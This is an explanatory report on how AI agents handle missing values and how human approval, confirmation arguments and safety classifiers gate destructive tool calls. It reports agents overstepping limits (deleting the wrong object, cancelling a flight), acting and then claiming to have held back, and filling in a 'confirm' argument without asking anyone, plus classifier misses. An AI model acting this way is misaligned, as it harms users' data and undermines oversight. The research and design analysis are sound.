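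A later forum thread seems to contradict this fix. On June 18, seven weeks after the announcement, a customer who was clearing out empty duplicates from the command line deleted a live project and its database. Railway replied that deletions through the command line or the API "take effect immediately and permanently" and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard (whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). The customer had no backups, and the thread closed with no report of a recovery.

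The changelog and the reply can both be right, because the changelog covers volumes and this customer had deleted a whole project. But Abdelwahab had written that "all deletes" now had a 48-hour delay, and Railway's published code for its command-line program also suggests a delay for projects. A version from about that time sends Railway a request to schedule a project's deletion rather than delete it immediately, though its confirmation prompt warns that the action "cannot be undone".

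Deleting a project may still have removed its volumes immediately, or the reply may have repeated the old rule. A 48-hour window could also have run out, since the reply came about two days after the deletion. The thread doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The same code may explain how the live project was deleted along with the empty ones. A user can identify a project by name, and if several projects share that name, the program takes the first match in its list. The confirmation prompt shows only the name, so it would look right whichever project the program had picked. The customer called the empty projects duplicates, but the thread doesn't include their names or the command that deleted the live one.

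The evidence that the fix worked is better for single volumes. In August, a customer tried five times to delete an unused volume, using the command line and the API. The software reported success each time, but the volume was still there (meirelon, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). Railway explained that the first attempt had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour window.

The grace period was now safer but no easier to see. The success message did not mention it, and Railway's API documentation, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, still described the deletion as permanent that month. The customer suggested that the message read "queued for deletion — retained for 48h".

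## What agents do when an instruction leaves a value out

If a tool requires a value and the user hasn't given one, the model has to find it, ask for it or guess.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to draft medication orders, and a doctor tells it to restart Mrs. Ahmed's bisoprolol. Her record lists the drug without a dose, but the ordering tool requires one. The agent can ask the doctor what dose she takes at home and wait for the answer. It can state an assumption and proceed, drafting an order for 5 mg with a note that the record gave no dose and that 5 mg is the software's standard dose. Or it can proceed silently, drafting the same order without the note.

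The note shows the doctor where the value came from, but it helps only if the doctor reads it in time. If the agent just drafts orders, the doctor can correct the dose before signing, provided the note appears on the signing screen. If the agent can place orders itself, the doctor reads the note after the order has gone to the pharmacy.

The instruction may also fail to identify the patient. If there are two Mrs. Ahmeds on the ward and the agent picks one, it may order the right dose for the wrong person. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents guess like this, mostly in computing and office tasks.

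### Guessing which object the user meant

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on routine maintenance of software systems, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a program's code) or silencing an alert. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of task, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behavior.

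For each task, they wrote one complete instruction and swapped phrases in it to make 31 variants. The variants differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify its target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or would spread through a shared system and be impossible to undo (two levels). For example, a precise instruction names the branch to delete, while a vague one may refer only to "the old one". The 4 × 4 × 2 combinations give 32 versions of each task and 2,208 in total. The simulated system, the tools and the correct action were the same in all 32 versions.

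A program scores each run by comparing the system before and after, using a list of what the agent should have changed and a list of what it should have left alone. The scoring doesn't rely on the agent's own account. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. An agent crosses a boundary if it changes the wrong object or does more than the task requires, such as deleting the right branch with a command that also removes others.

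Ji and colleagues turned off approval, so nobody could stop a bad command. The results therefore show what agents attempt. A person reviewing each command might have caught some of the errors.

The paper's abstract states that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. But the detailed results show that these percentages cover only runs in which the agent acted. Of all runs, 27.0% to 46.3% crossed a boundary:

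| Host and model | Acted | Asked the user | Crossed a boundary (all runs) | Crossed a boundary (runs in which it acted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

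The percentages for all runs better indicate how often such instructions lead to a wrong action. Neither set of percentages predicts how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use, because the benchmark uses every level of vagueness equally often, and three quarters of its instructions leave some doubt about the target.

In four of the five combinations, agents that acted crossed a boundary at nearly the same rate. DeepSeek-V4 had the most errors and the most safe successes overall because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer errors because it asked more often, but it was about as likely to make an error when it acted.

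### Unclear targets and ignored warnings

Unclear targets reduced safe successes the most. When the instruction named the target precisely, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest targets, that share fell to 8.6%, and agents changed the wrong object in 75.1% of these runs. Making the action unclear had a smaller effect, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

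Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can often work out a vague action if it knows the target. If someone asks it to "deal with" a particular branch that was merged months ago, deleting the branch is a reasonable guess. But if there are three old branches and someone asks it to delete "the old branch", nothing in the system shows which one the person meant. The agents they tested picked a plausible candidate from the surrounding files instead of asking. Even with the vaguest targets, they acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the combination of host and model.

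Signs that a mistake would have serious consequences barely changed how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production system. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs.

This may be because a warning about production doesn't identify the missing information. An agent that finds three old branches can ask which one to delete, but the word "production" doesn't suggest a particular question. Still, the warning is a good reason to be less willing to guess. A careful administrator who wasn't sure which of three databases to delete would check more thoroughly if customers were using them.

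The test of this effect was fairly weak. It had only two levels, and it changed the instruction's wording but not the simulated system, so an agent that inspected the system may have found no sign of greater danger.

The host also affects how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own host, but in only 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, though they did not test this.

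### When a required value is missing

UnderSpecBench tested small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, and larger ones might ask more sensibly. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing parameter, that makes it wrong to act, so the agent should refuse or ask.

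A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score above 25%. On the pairs with a missing parameter, scores ranged from 34.2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some of those failures occurred on the complete request, so they had nothing to do with asking for a missing value. Among pairs where the model carried out the complete request correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling the incomplete request correctly 76.1% of the time.

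An agent passes an incomplete task that would change something only if it leaves the critical action undone and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. An agent that stops silently fails, because the user doesn't learn what is missing. An agent that acts while expressing doubts also fails. In the bisoprolol example, an agent that ordered 5 mg would fail even if it told the doctor that it had assumed the dose.

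That rule is right for irreversible actions but would be too strict for most calendar events. Someone who asks for a meeting on Thursday at ten would probably rather get a one-hour event, with a note that the length is a guess, than be asked how long the meeting should be.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should not have acted, it acted anyway and then told the user that it had held back. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the passenger without a seat.

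Liu and colleagues also found that models were no more careful when an action would change something. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that called for a change, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that called only for information. The instruction's wording explains this result less easily than it does the one in UnderSpecBench, because these tasks actually differed in what the agent would do.

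### Limits that nobody mentioned

A missing dose is relatively easy to detect because the tool requires one. An instruction can also leave out a limit, such as which files the agent must not open, and this is harder to detect because no field is left empty.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, compared these cases. They took 48 office and computing tasks and made the goal, the context or the limits of each one either vague or missing. They then ran every combination of five models and four hosts, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and stayed within the limits in 98.7%. These are the results for four of the six incomplete versions:

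| What the instruction lacked | Agent asked | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits vague | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked for clarification most often when they didn't know what to produce. They rarely asked about limits, probably because they could finish the work without knowing them. When the instructions left out limits, agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but they broke the omitted limits in more than 95% of runs.

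The zero in the last row is partly due to how the researchers wrote the tasks. In one task, an agent has to find times for a meeting. The complete instruction forbids opening protected profiles, and the tool's description says that the profile contains private information. The version without limits omits both and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens the profile is following its instructions.

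The version with vague limits is a fairer test because it gives the agent a specific conflict to ask about. For the same task, it still forbids the agent to retrieve anything clearly secret, but the tool descriptions suggest that the agent needs the protected material to finish. Across all the tasks with vague limits, agents asked in only 5.8% of runs and broke the limits in more than half.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, which partly explains why so few tasks with a missing goal were finished. To estimate the effect of answering, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instruction. The share of runs that finished the task within the limits rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the limits were missing, because agents hardly ever asked in those runs.

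A doctor might ask an agent to order amoxicillin without mentioning that the patient is allergic to penicillin. Every required field can still be filled in, so the agent has no obvious reason to ask about allergies. That information has to come from the patient's record or the software's allergy check. Leaving out an optional value, such as the time zone in Google's calendar tool, doesn't prompt a question either.

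### When a stated assumption works better than a question

A silent assumption can be hard to find even in careful work. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They gave the agents research questions with details removed, such as the period or country of interest.

The resulting reports met significantly fewer of the criteria for answering the original question. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the text about as well as before. A reader who checked the citations would therefore find few problems, even if the report covered the wrong country. The agents often didn't notice that a detail was missing, and even when they noticed, they often went ahead without asking.

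Asking might not have been enough, because people don't always know what they have left out. Wen and colleagues also examined three junior researchers' conversations with a research agent over two weeks. They looked at 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after reading the answer. In 176, the final question contained information that the original lacked, most often about scope.

Researchers who ask an agent for a report might not have been able to supply the missing details at the start. The agent could state its assumption at the top of the report and let the user correct it, which takes some time but does no lasting harm. If the agent is assuming which database to delete, the user needs to correct any mistake before the deletion.

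### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asks about every missing value is impractical. Google's software can fill in at least eight values when someone books a simple call with the bank, and few people would answer eight questions to do that. Most would probably start accepting whatever the agent suggested, much as doctors dismiss most of their medication alerts.

An agent that always asks would get a perfect score on a test made up only of incomplete requests. Including complete requests shows how often an agent holds back when it should act. In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same overall, at 59.5% and 59.4%. But Gemini carried out 90.5% of the tasks it should have, compared with 76.5% for Opus, and held back on 65.4% of the tasks it shouldn't have carried out, compared with 79.0% for Opus. Opus would therefore be safer for deleting databases but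 more irritating than Gemini for booking meetings.

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to ask only when the answer is likely to improve the result. In their example, two flights on the same airline arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive helps the agent choose between them, but asking which airline the user prefers doesn't, even though the answer reveals something about the user.

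During training, CLEAT runs the same task from the same point several times with a particular question and several times without it. The value of the question is the difference between the average scores:

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*)

Here *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is the missing information, such as a travel date. *Q* is the expected score if the agent asks for *z* first, and *V* is the expected score if it proceeds without asking. Both scores include any penalty the test sets for asking. A small additional model learns to predict *g*, and the agent asks the question with the highest predicted *g* if it is above zero.

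For the bisoprolol order, suppose that a correct dose scores 1, a wrong dose scores 0, interrupting the doctor subtracts 0.05, and the doctor's answer is right 99% of the time. If the record contains nothing about the dose and the standard dose is right for 40% of patients, asking raises the expected score by 0.59 before the penalty, so the agent should ask. If the agent can find the dose in a recent letter that is right 97% of the time, asking raises the expected score by only 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 penalty, so it shouldn't ask.

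The answer changes if a wrong dose is dangerous. If a wrong dose scores −20 instead of 0, the expected score is 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37 for using the letter and 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 for asking. The gain from asking is now 0.42, so the agent should ask even though it has the letter. The agents in UnderSpecBench did not adjust in this way, and guessed about as readily when the instruction described a production system as when it did not.

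Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on IN3, a set of complete and incomplete requests. An agent is right if it asks about an incomplete request or proceeds with a complete one. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was right 65.7% of the time before training with CLEAT and 84.0% after, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative method.

This shows that training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask, rather than just making it ask more. But another model simulated the users, and real people may give vague answers or none. CLEAT also applies no penalty for asking unless a test sets one, so in tests without a penalty it will ask even when the expected improvement is tiny.

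An agent that knows when to ask may still not ask for everything it needs. On the incomplete requests in IN3, the trained agent recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. In another test, it obtained all the missing information in only 34.9% of tasks. Such an agent might ask the doctor for Mrs. Ahmed's dose of bisoprolol but guess how often she takes it.

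## Whether a person is asked before an agent acts

An agent that picks the wrong volume or dose does no harm if someone rejects the command before it runs. Under the Model Context Protocol, the host can show an approval prompt and the server can request confirmation through elicitation, but the standard doesn't make either program responsible for getting approval.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of both kinds of program to find out how often either asks the user before acting. One server they describe has a tool that deletes an entire database. It asks the user to confirm, but if the host can't relay the question, it deletes the database anyway. Several well-known hosts, including the coding assistant Cline and OpenAI's kit for building agents, don't relay such questions by default and show no prompt of their own. A user who connects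 one of these hosts to this server can lose a database without anyone approving the deletion.

### What servers do before a destructive action

The official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, listed 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were suitable for the study by Yao and colleagues. They selected the 200 most popular and another 800 at random. They called a tool destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

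A simple program flagged tools that looked destructive, for instance because their names contained "delete" or "send". Two language models from different companies then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third model settled their disagreements. They judged 269 of the tools destructive and sorted them into five levels of confirmation. These are the estimated shares for all destructive tools in the registry's eligible repositories:

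| What the server does before a destructive action | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Marks the tool as destructive, but doesn't ask | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no server-side confirmation (top two rows combined; 95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between those two rows is much less certain, because the flagging program missed most destructive tools. In 40 repositories where the models listed every tool, the program had flagged only 54 of 319 destructive ones. The estimate includes the missed tools, so it depends heavily on those 40 repositories.

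Two people checked 60 of the models' classifications and agreed with the level of confirmation in 58. They disagreed with the models more often about which actions are destructive, always because the models had included reversible ones, such as renaming a project.

Very few servers ask the user anything. Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, and 19 contain tools that use it by default before a destructive action, 168 tools in all. When the host can't relay the question, 38 of these tools do not act, 30 go ahead, and 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead.

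### A confirmation that the model can supply

A tool of this last kind has an extra argument, often called `confirm`. If the argument is missing, the server returns a message such as "Set confirm=true to delete", and the model can send the call again. With such an argument, the invented volume deletion would look like this:

```
delete_volume
  volume_id: "vol-7f3a"
  confirm:   true
```

A `confirm` value of "true" doesn't show the server whether anyone agreed to the deletion. The model may have asked the user first, or it may have filled in the argument because the schema listed it. In one set of 160 runs, Yao and colleagues had a model delete a note through a tool with this argument. In 135 of them, the model set `confirm` to true on its first call, before the server had requested it and without asking the user.

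That did no harm, since the user had asked for the deletion. But the model would presumably also have filled in the argument if it had picked the wrong note. A hospital wouldn't count a pharmacist's signature as a second check if the doctor's software could sign for the pharmacist. The `--yes` option in Railway's command-line program has the same weakness when an agent writes the command.

The confirmation argument lets a server respond to the first, unconfirmed call with a preview of what it would delete, and a careful model may detect a mistake in that preview. But the argument doesn't require a person to approve the deletion before it happens.

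### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 popular open-source hosts. Of these, 25 were finished applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 were kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens in each host's code when a new user makes an ordinary tool call. A second agent from another company repeated the work for 20 of the hosts and got the same results.

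Seven hosts, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, asked the user before ordinary calls. Whether Codex CLI asked depended on how the server had marked the tool. Qwen Code left the decision to a language model. The other 32 hosts, which were 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 kits, had no approval step by default.

Whether a host prompts the user for approval is thus also a default. A user can often switch approval on, but the studies of order sets suggest that many people will keep the setting they are given.

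Other counts are more reassuring because they measure whether a host can ask, not whether it does so on a new installation. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, used a language model to classify 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub. Of the 1,714 they could classify, 638 (37.2%) had a step that holds a tool call until the user approves it. More of them (77.2%) let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance. One in five had neither control.

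Majeed and colleagues report that 5ire, a desktop chat program, has an approval step in which the user can allow a tool once, always or never. Yao and colleagues list it among the programs that don't ask by default. The two teams may have examined different versions, or the step may be switched off for new users.

Commercial products offer approval more often. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 widely used agent systems and found some form of approval during a task in 15. Some require approval for every command, and others only when a command matches a pattern on a list of dangerous ones or would reach outside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do limited damage. A few systems let the user edit the command before approving it, but the most common design adds an "always allow" button to the usual yes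 and no.

An "always allow" button usually covers a tool or a type of command, regardless of the values it runs with. If the developer in the volume example clicks it while clearing out staging, the next call to `delete_volume` runs without a prompt, even if the machine's settings have since changed to production. Wang and colleagues found that such permissions mostly accumulate, and that only two of the 21 systems had any way to narrow them.

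### Why each side leaves confirmation to the other

Server developers have some reason to expect the host to ask. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off the server's own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server can't detect whether the host has already shown a prompt, so if it always asked, users whose hosts also ask would have to approve everything twice. If it blocked calls whenever it couldn't ask, it would stop working on most hosts.

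The developers of agent kits expect someone else to ask as well. Twelve of the 16 kits offer an approval option or a place to add one, but whoever builds the finished application decides whether to use it. That developer may assume that a server with a dangerous tool will guard the tool itself. Some developers of autonomous agents don't want approval prompts and rely on sandboxes instead.

Each of these choices is defensible on its own, but together they leave a gap because the standard doesn't specify what a server should do when the host can't relay its question. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that a server could refuse only when nobody had been asked.

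### The price of asking more often

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether the default settings would require human approval. In the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs would run without enforced approval. The host would prompt for approval in 31.9% of pairs and the server in about 3%. Across all 41 hosts, including the kits, 74.9% of pairs would run without enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, among them Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the share for applications from 60.7% to 47.5%.

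Every pair counts equally, whether the application has a thousand users or millions, so these figures don't give the proportion of actual deletions that run without approval. They are more useful for comparing remedies. For the 25 applications, the results would be:

| Change | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User is asked about a non-destructive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
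| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions achieves little because so few servers ask any. Making every destructive tool refuse would stop unapproved calls, but it would also stop most approved ones. In about one in seven pairs across all 41 hosts, the server would refuse a call that the user had just approved in the host.

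Prompting for every tool not marked safe would prevent most unapproved destructive calls, but users would see far more prompts for harmless ones. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to tools that look risky, five of them to tools that are destructive, and the calls are spread evenly over the tools and applications in the study. The new rule would prevent about three unapproved destructive calls and add about 48 prompts for harmless ones, or roughly 17 extra prompts for each additional destructive call that a user is asked about.

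The 82.6% covers only tools that the flagging program picked out as possibly destructive. Tools that only read data could add more prompts, since even a tool that lists files would trigger one if its developer hadn't marked it as safe.

### How servers mark their tools

The marks are called tool annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four that bear on risk. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a developer leaves them out, the defaults describe the riskiest case, a tool that changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and deals with the outside world.

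A default that assumes the worst is sensible for a dangerous tool, but it is why the stricter rule would produce so many prompts. Many developers don't annotate any of their tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started 195 randomly chosen servers of the kind users install on their own machines. The servers offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of these had no annotations. Developers had annotated either all of a server's tools or none.

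*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, by Trofimov and Novikov (2026), covers 98,291 tools on remote servers. Of these, 26.0% had no annotations. The share rises to 47.2% without one publisher, which accounted for 45% of the tools and had annotated all of them. Only 3.1% of all the tools declared a destructive operation.

Better annotations would therefore reduce the number of prompts, because a host could skip the prompt for a tool that its developer had marked as read-only. But a mark is only the developer's description, and under the standard, hosts are not to trust it unless they trust the server. The 5.4% of pairs that would still run without approval involve destructive tools that seem to be marked as safe. The true figure is probably higher, since Yao and colleagues put it at 10.6% or more across all 41 hosts when they included tools that the flagging program had missed.

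Hosts also make little use of the marks they receive. In 39 of the 41 hosts, marking a tool as destructive did not change whether the user was asked before the agent used it.

Even an accurate annotation applies to the whole tool, not to a particular call. `delete_volume` gets the same mark whether it deletes an empty test disk or the production database, and a database tool that accepts any query has to be marked for the most harmful query it could run. A group working on the standard is considering whether software should determine some annotations when the tool is called.

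### Approval rates and attention

Yao and colleagues counted whether a person had to approve a call, but they did not count whether that person read it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%, from which the company infers that many users are clicking by reflex.

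Users may be approving prompts without reading them, but the approval rate can't show whether they are, just as override rates can't show whether doctors read medication alerts. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts, which is more than Claude Code's users approve.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, so the same people evidently do push back at times. The contrast with commands doesn't show that they neglect to review commands, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes.

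A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

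These testers would have seemed to perform well if judged only by their approval rate. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a tester who rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands and approved everything else would have an approval rate of about 99.9%, compared with 99% for a perfect reviewer.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose customers use the database. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published the test to argue for a feature that replaces the prompts. Even if developers were four times as attentive to their own systems, they would still miss nearly half of such commands.

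Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed to the problem in 80 of them. The paper attributes users' reliance on automatic approval to the hundreds of prompts they could otherwise face in a session.

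Turning off prompts doesn't always mean that people have stopped supervising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting works well when an agent is heading the wrong way on a long task, but it would have been little help to PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

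### A classifier in place of the person

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans have used "auto mode" unless the user has chosen another setting. A separate model, the classifier, checks risky calls and blocks those it considers dangerous or outside what the user asked for. Claude then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software resumes asking for approval. In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

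Auto mode also addresses values the model has guessed. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this, because the user never named that job and it might belong to someone else.

An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

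The earlier version of the classifier based its decision on the user's messages and the agent's calls, and left out the results that tools returned. A hidden default appears in neither the messages nor the calls. If a setting on the machine directs a deletion to production, a classifier that reads only the volume ID has no more information than a person reading the same line. Anthropic has since filled one such gap by giving the classifier the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code.

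## Showing the approver every value that will take effect

The Model Context Protocol advises hosts to show users a tool's inputs, but this covers only the arguments written into the call. In the hypothetical volume deletion, the screen would therefore show the volume's ID but not the grace period, the deployment environment or what happens to the backups.

The arguments on the screen can also differ from the values that take effect. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on large groups of machines, normally discards any field it doesn't recognize, returns a warning and carries out the rest of the request. If an agent misspells the name of an optional setting, the approver sees the value the agent wrote, but the server uses its own default. (The system's standard command-line program avoids this by having the server reject such requests.)

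The software has to work out the effective values before the person decides whether to approve the call. The host first sends the call as a dry run, which changes nothing. The server applies every default and returns the effective values with the source of each. The host displays them, and the person's approval covers only those values. If any of them changes before the action runs, the server refuses to act and the host asks for approval again.

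MCP has no standard way to request a dry run. Kubernetes and Terraform, a program for managing cloud resources, have let human administrators preview changes for years, and their documentation describes what a preview can't predict.

### Dry runs in Kubernetes

When an administrator adds `dryRun=All` to a request to create, change or delete something, the server processes the request as usual but doesn't store the result. It fills in defaults, lets any installed add-ons modify the request, checks that the result is valid, and returns the object it would have stored. If the request would trigger an add-on that has side effects and doesn't support dry runs, the request fails.

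The preview and the real request run through the same code, so they can't become inconsistent the way a handwritten schema and a function can.

Some values in the preview will still differ from the real ones. The server generates new random names, unique IDs, timestamps and some network addresses each time, and an approver rarely needs those. But according to the Kubernetes documentation, users also shouldn't rely on the preview for any field that an add-on sets, and add-ons are a common source of defaults.

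A dry run also stops too early to show everything a deletion does. When the server receives a real deletion request, it marks the object for removal, and other programs may then start their own cleanup. A dry run marks nothing, so those programs never start and the response can't list what they would remove. The preview could therefore confirm that a volume exists without showing that its backups would be deleted too.

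Previewing a change requires the same permissions as making it, so a company that wants its agent to preview deletions but not carry them out would have to keep the credential away from the agent. For example, it could store the credential in an MCP server that deletes only after a person approves.

The dry-run setting also has a risky default. According to the documentation, a request that ends in `?dryRun` with no value is an ordinary request with side effects. An approver who saw `dryRun` in a deletion command could easily mistake the command for a preview.

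Kubernetes can also record some of what an approver would need to know about where values came from. Google's *What is Server-side Apply?* (2021) describes a feature that tracks which program manages each field of an object. But if an agent sets a field, the record lists the agent's program whether the user specified the value or the model guessed it.

### Saved plans in Terraform

Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, sets up servers, databases and other cloud resources from a written configuration. Before changing anything, it compares the configuration with what already exists and displays a plan. In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the sample configuration asks for a random name and specifies only its length, two words. The plan for that name has three values:

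```
+ resource "random_pet" "instance" {
    + id        = (known after apply)
    + length    = 2
    + separator = "-"
  }
```

The hyphen between the words is a default, and the plan includes it. Terraform hasn't generated the name yet, so it marks the name as unknown instead of leaving the line out. If the cloud company doesn't reveal what will happen to backups, a deletion tool could likewise mark that as unknown. However, the plan doesn't show that the developer wrote the length but not the hyphen.

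Terraform communicates with each cloud service through plug-ins, which may choose values for certain fields that the user left blank. A plug-in must mark any value it can't predict as unknown, and once a specific value appears in the plan, the plug-in must produce exactly that value. If the result differs, Terraform reports an error, according to HashiCorp's guide to writing plug-ins. Terraform catches some mismatches before making the change but others only afterwards, which can be too late to prevent a disk from being deleted.

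An administrator can save a Terraform plan to a file and apply it later, and Terraform then makes only the changes in that file. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that, without a saved plan, other changes to the system in the meantime may alter the final effect, and it advises checking the final plan again before applying it.

Saved plans go out of date too. According to an answer in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform gives each new version of its records a higher number and rejects a saved plan if the number has changed. But if someone changes a server through the cloud company's website, Terraform's records stay the same, so this check alone would not detect the change.

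A plan file also leaves out the kind of setting that sent the invented deletion to production. Terraform doesn't save the values of environment variables, which are settings that programs read from the machine. Omitting them is sensible because they often contain credentials, but it means that someone could review a plan on one machine and apply it on another with different credentials.

A saved plan isn't proof that anyone approved it. Terraform normally prompts for approval before making changes, but not when given a saved plan, a feature meant mainly for automated systems. An agent that can run both the plan and apply commands could save a plan and apply it without anyone reading it.

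Kubernetes and Terraform each have a feature for approving an agent's commands that the other lacks. A Kubernetes dry run uses the server's own code to fill in defaults, but the server fills them in again when it receives the real request. An administrator can make an update conditional on the object's version, so that the server rejects the update if the object has changed since that version. This check doesn't detect changes to the server's defaults. When Terraform applies a saved plan, it uses the values that the approver reviewed.

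### The volume deletion with its effective values

No single program in the deletion example has everything the approver needs. The hidden values come from the tool and the cloud company's server, while only the host has the developer's original request.

To combine them, the host would send the model's call to the tool as a dry run. The tool would add its default grace period and the environment setting, then ask the cloud company's server for a dry run of the deletion in that environment. The tool would return something like this to the host:

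```json
{
  "plan_id": "plan-91c2",
  "values": {
    "volume_id":   {"value": "vol-7f3a",   "source": "call"},
    "environment": {"value": "production", "source": "machine setting"},
    "grace_hours": {"value": 0,            "source": "tool default"},
    "backups":     {"value": "deleted",    "source": "cloud server"}
  }
}
```

To report where the grace period came from, the tool needs a small change. With `grace_hours: int = 0`, the function receives 0 whether the model sent that number or left it out. The developer could instead make the default an empty value, then have the function replace it with 0 and record the substitution.

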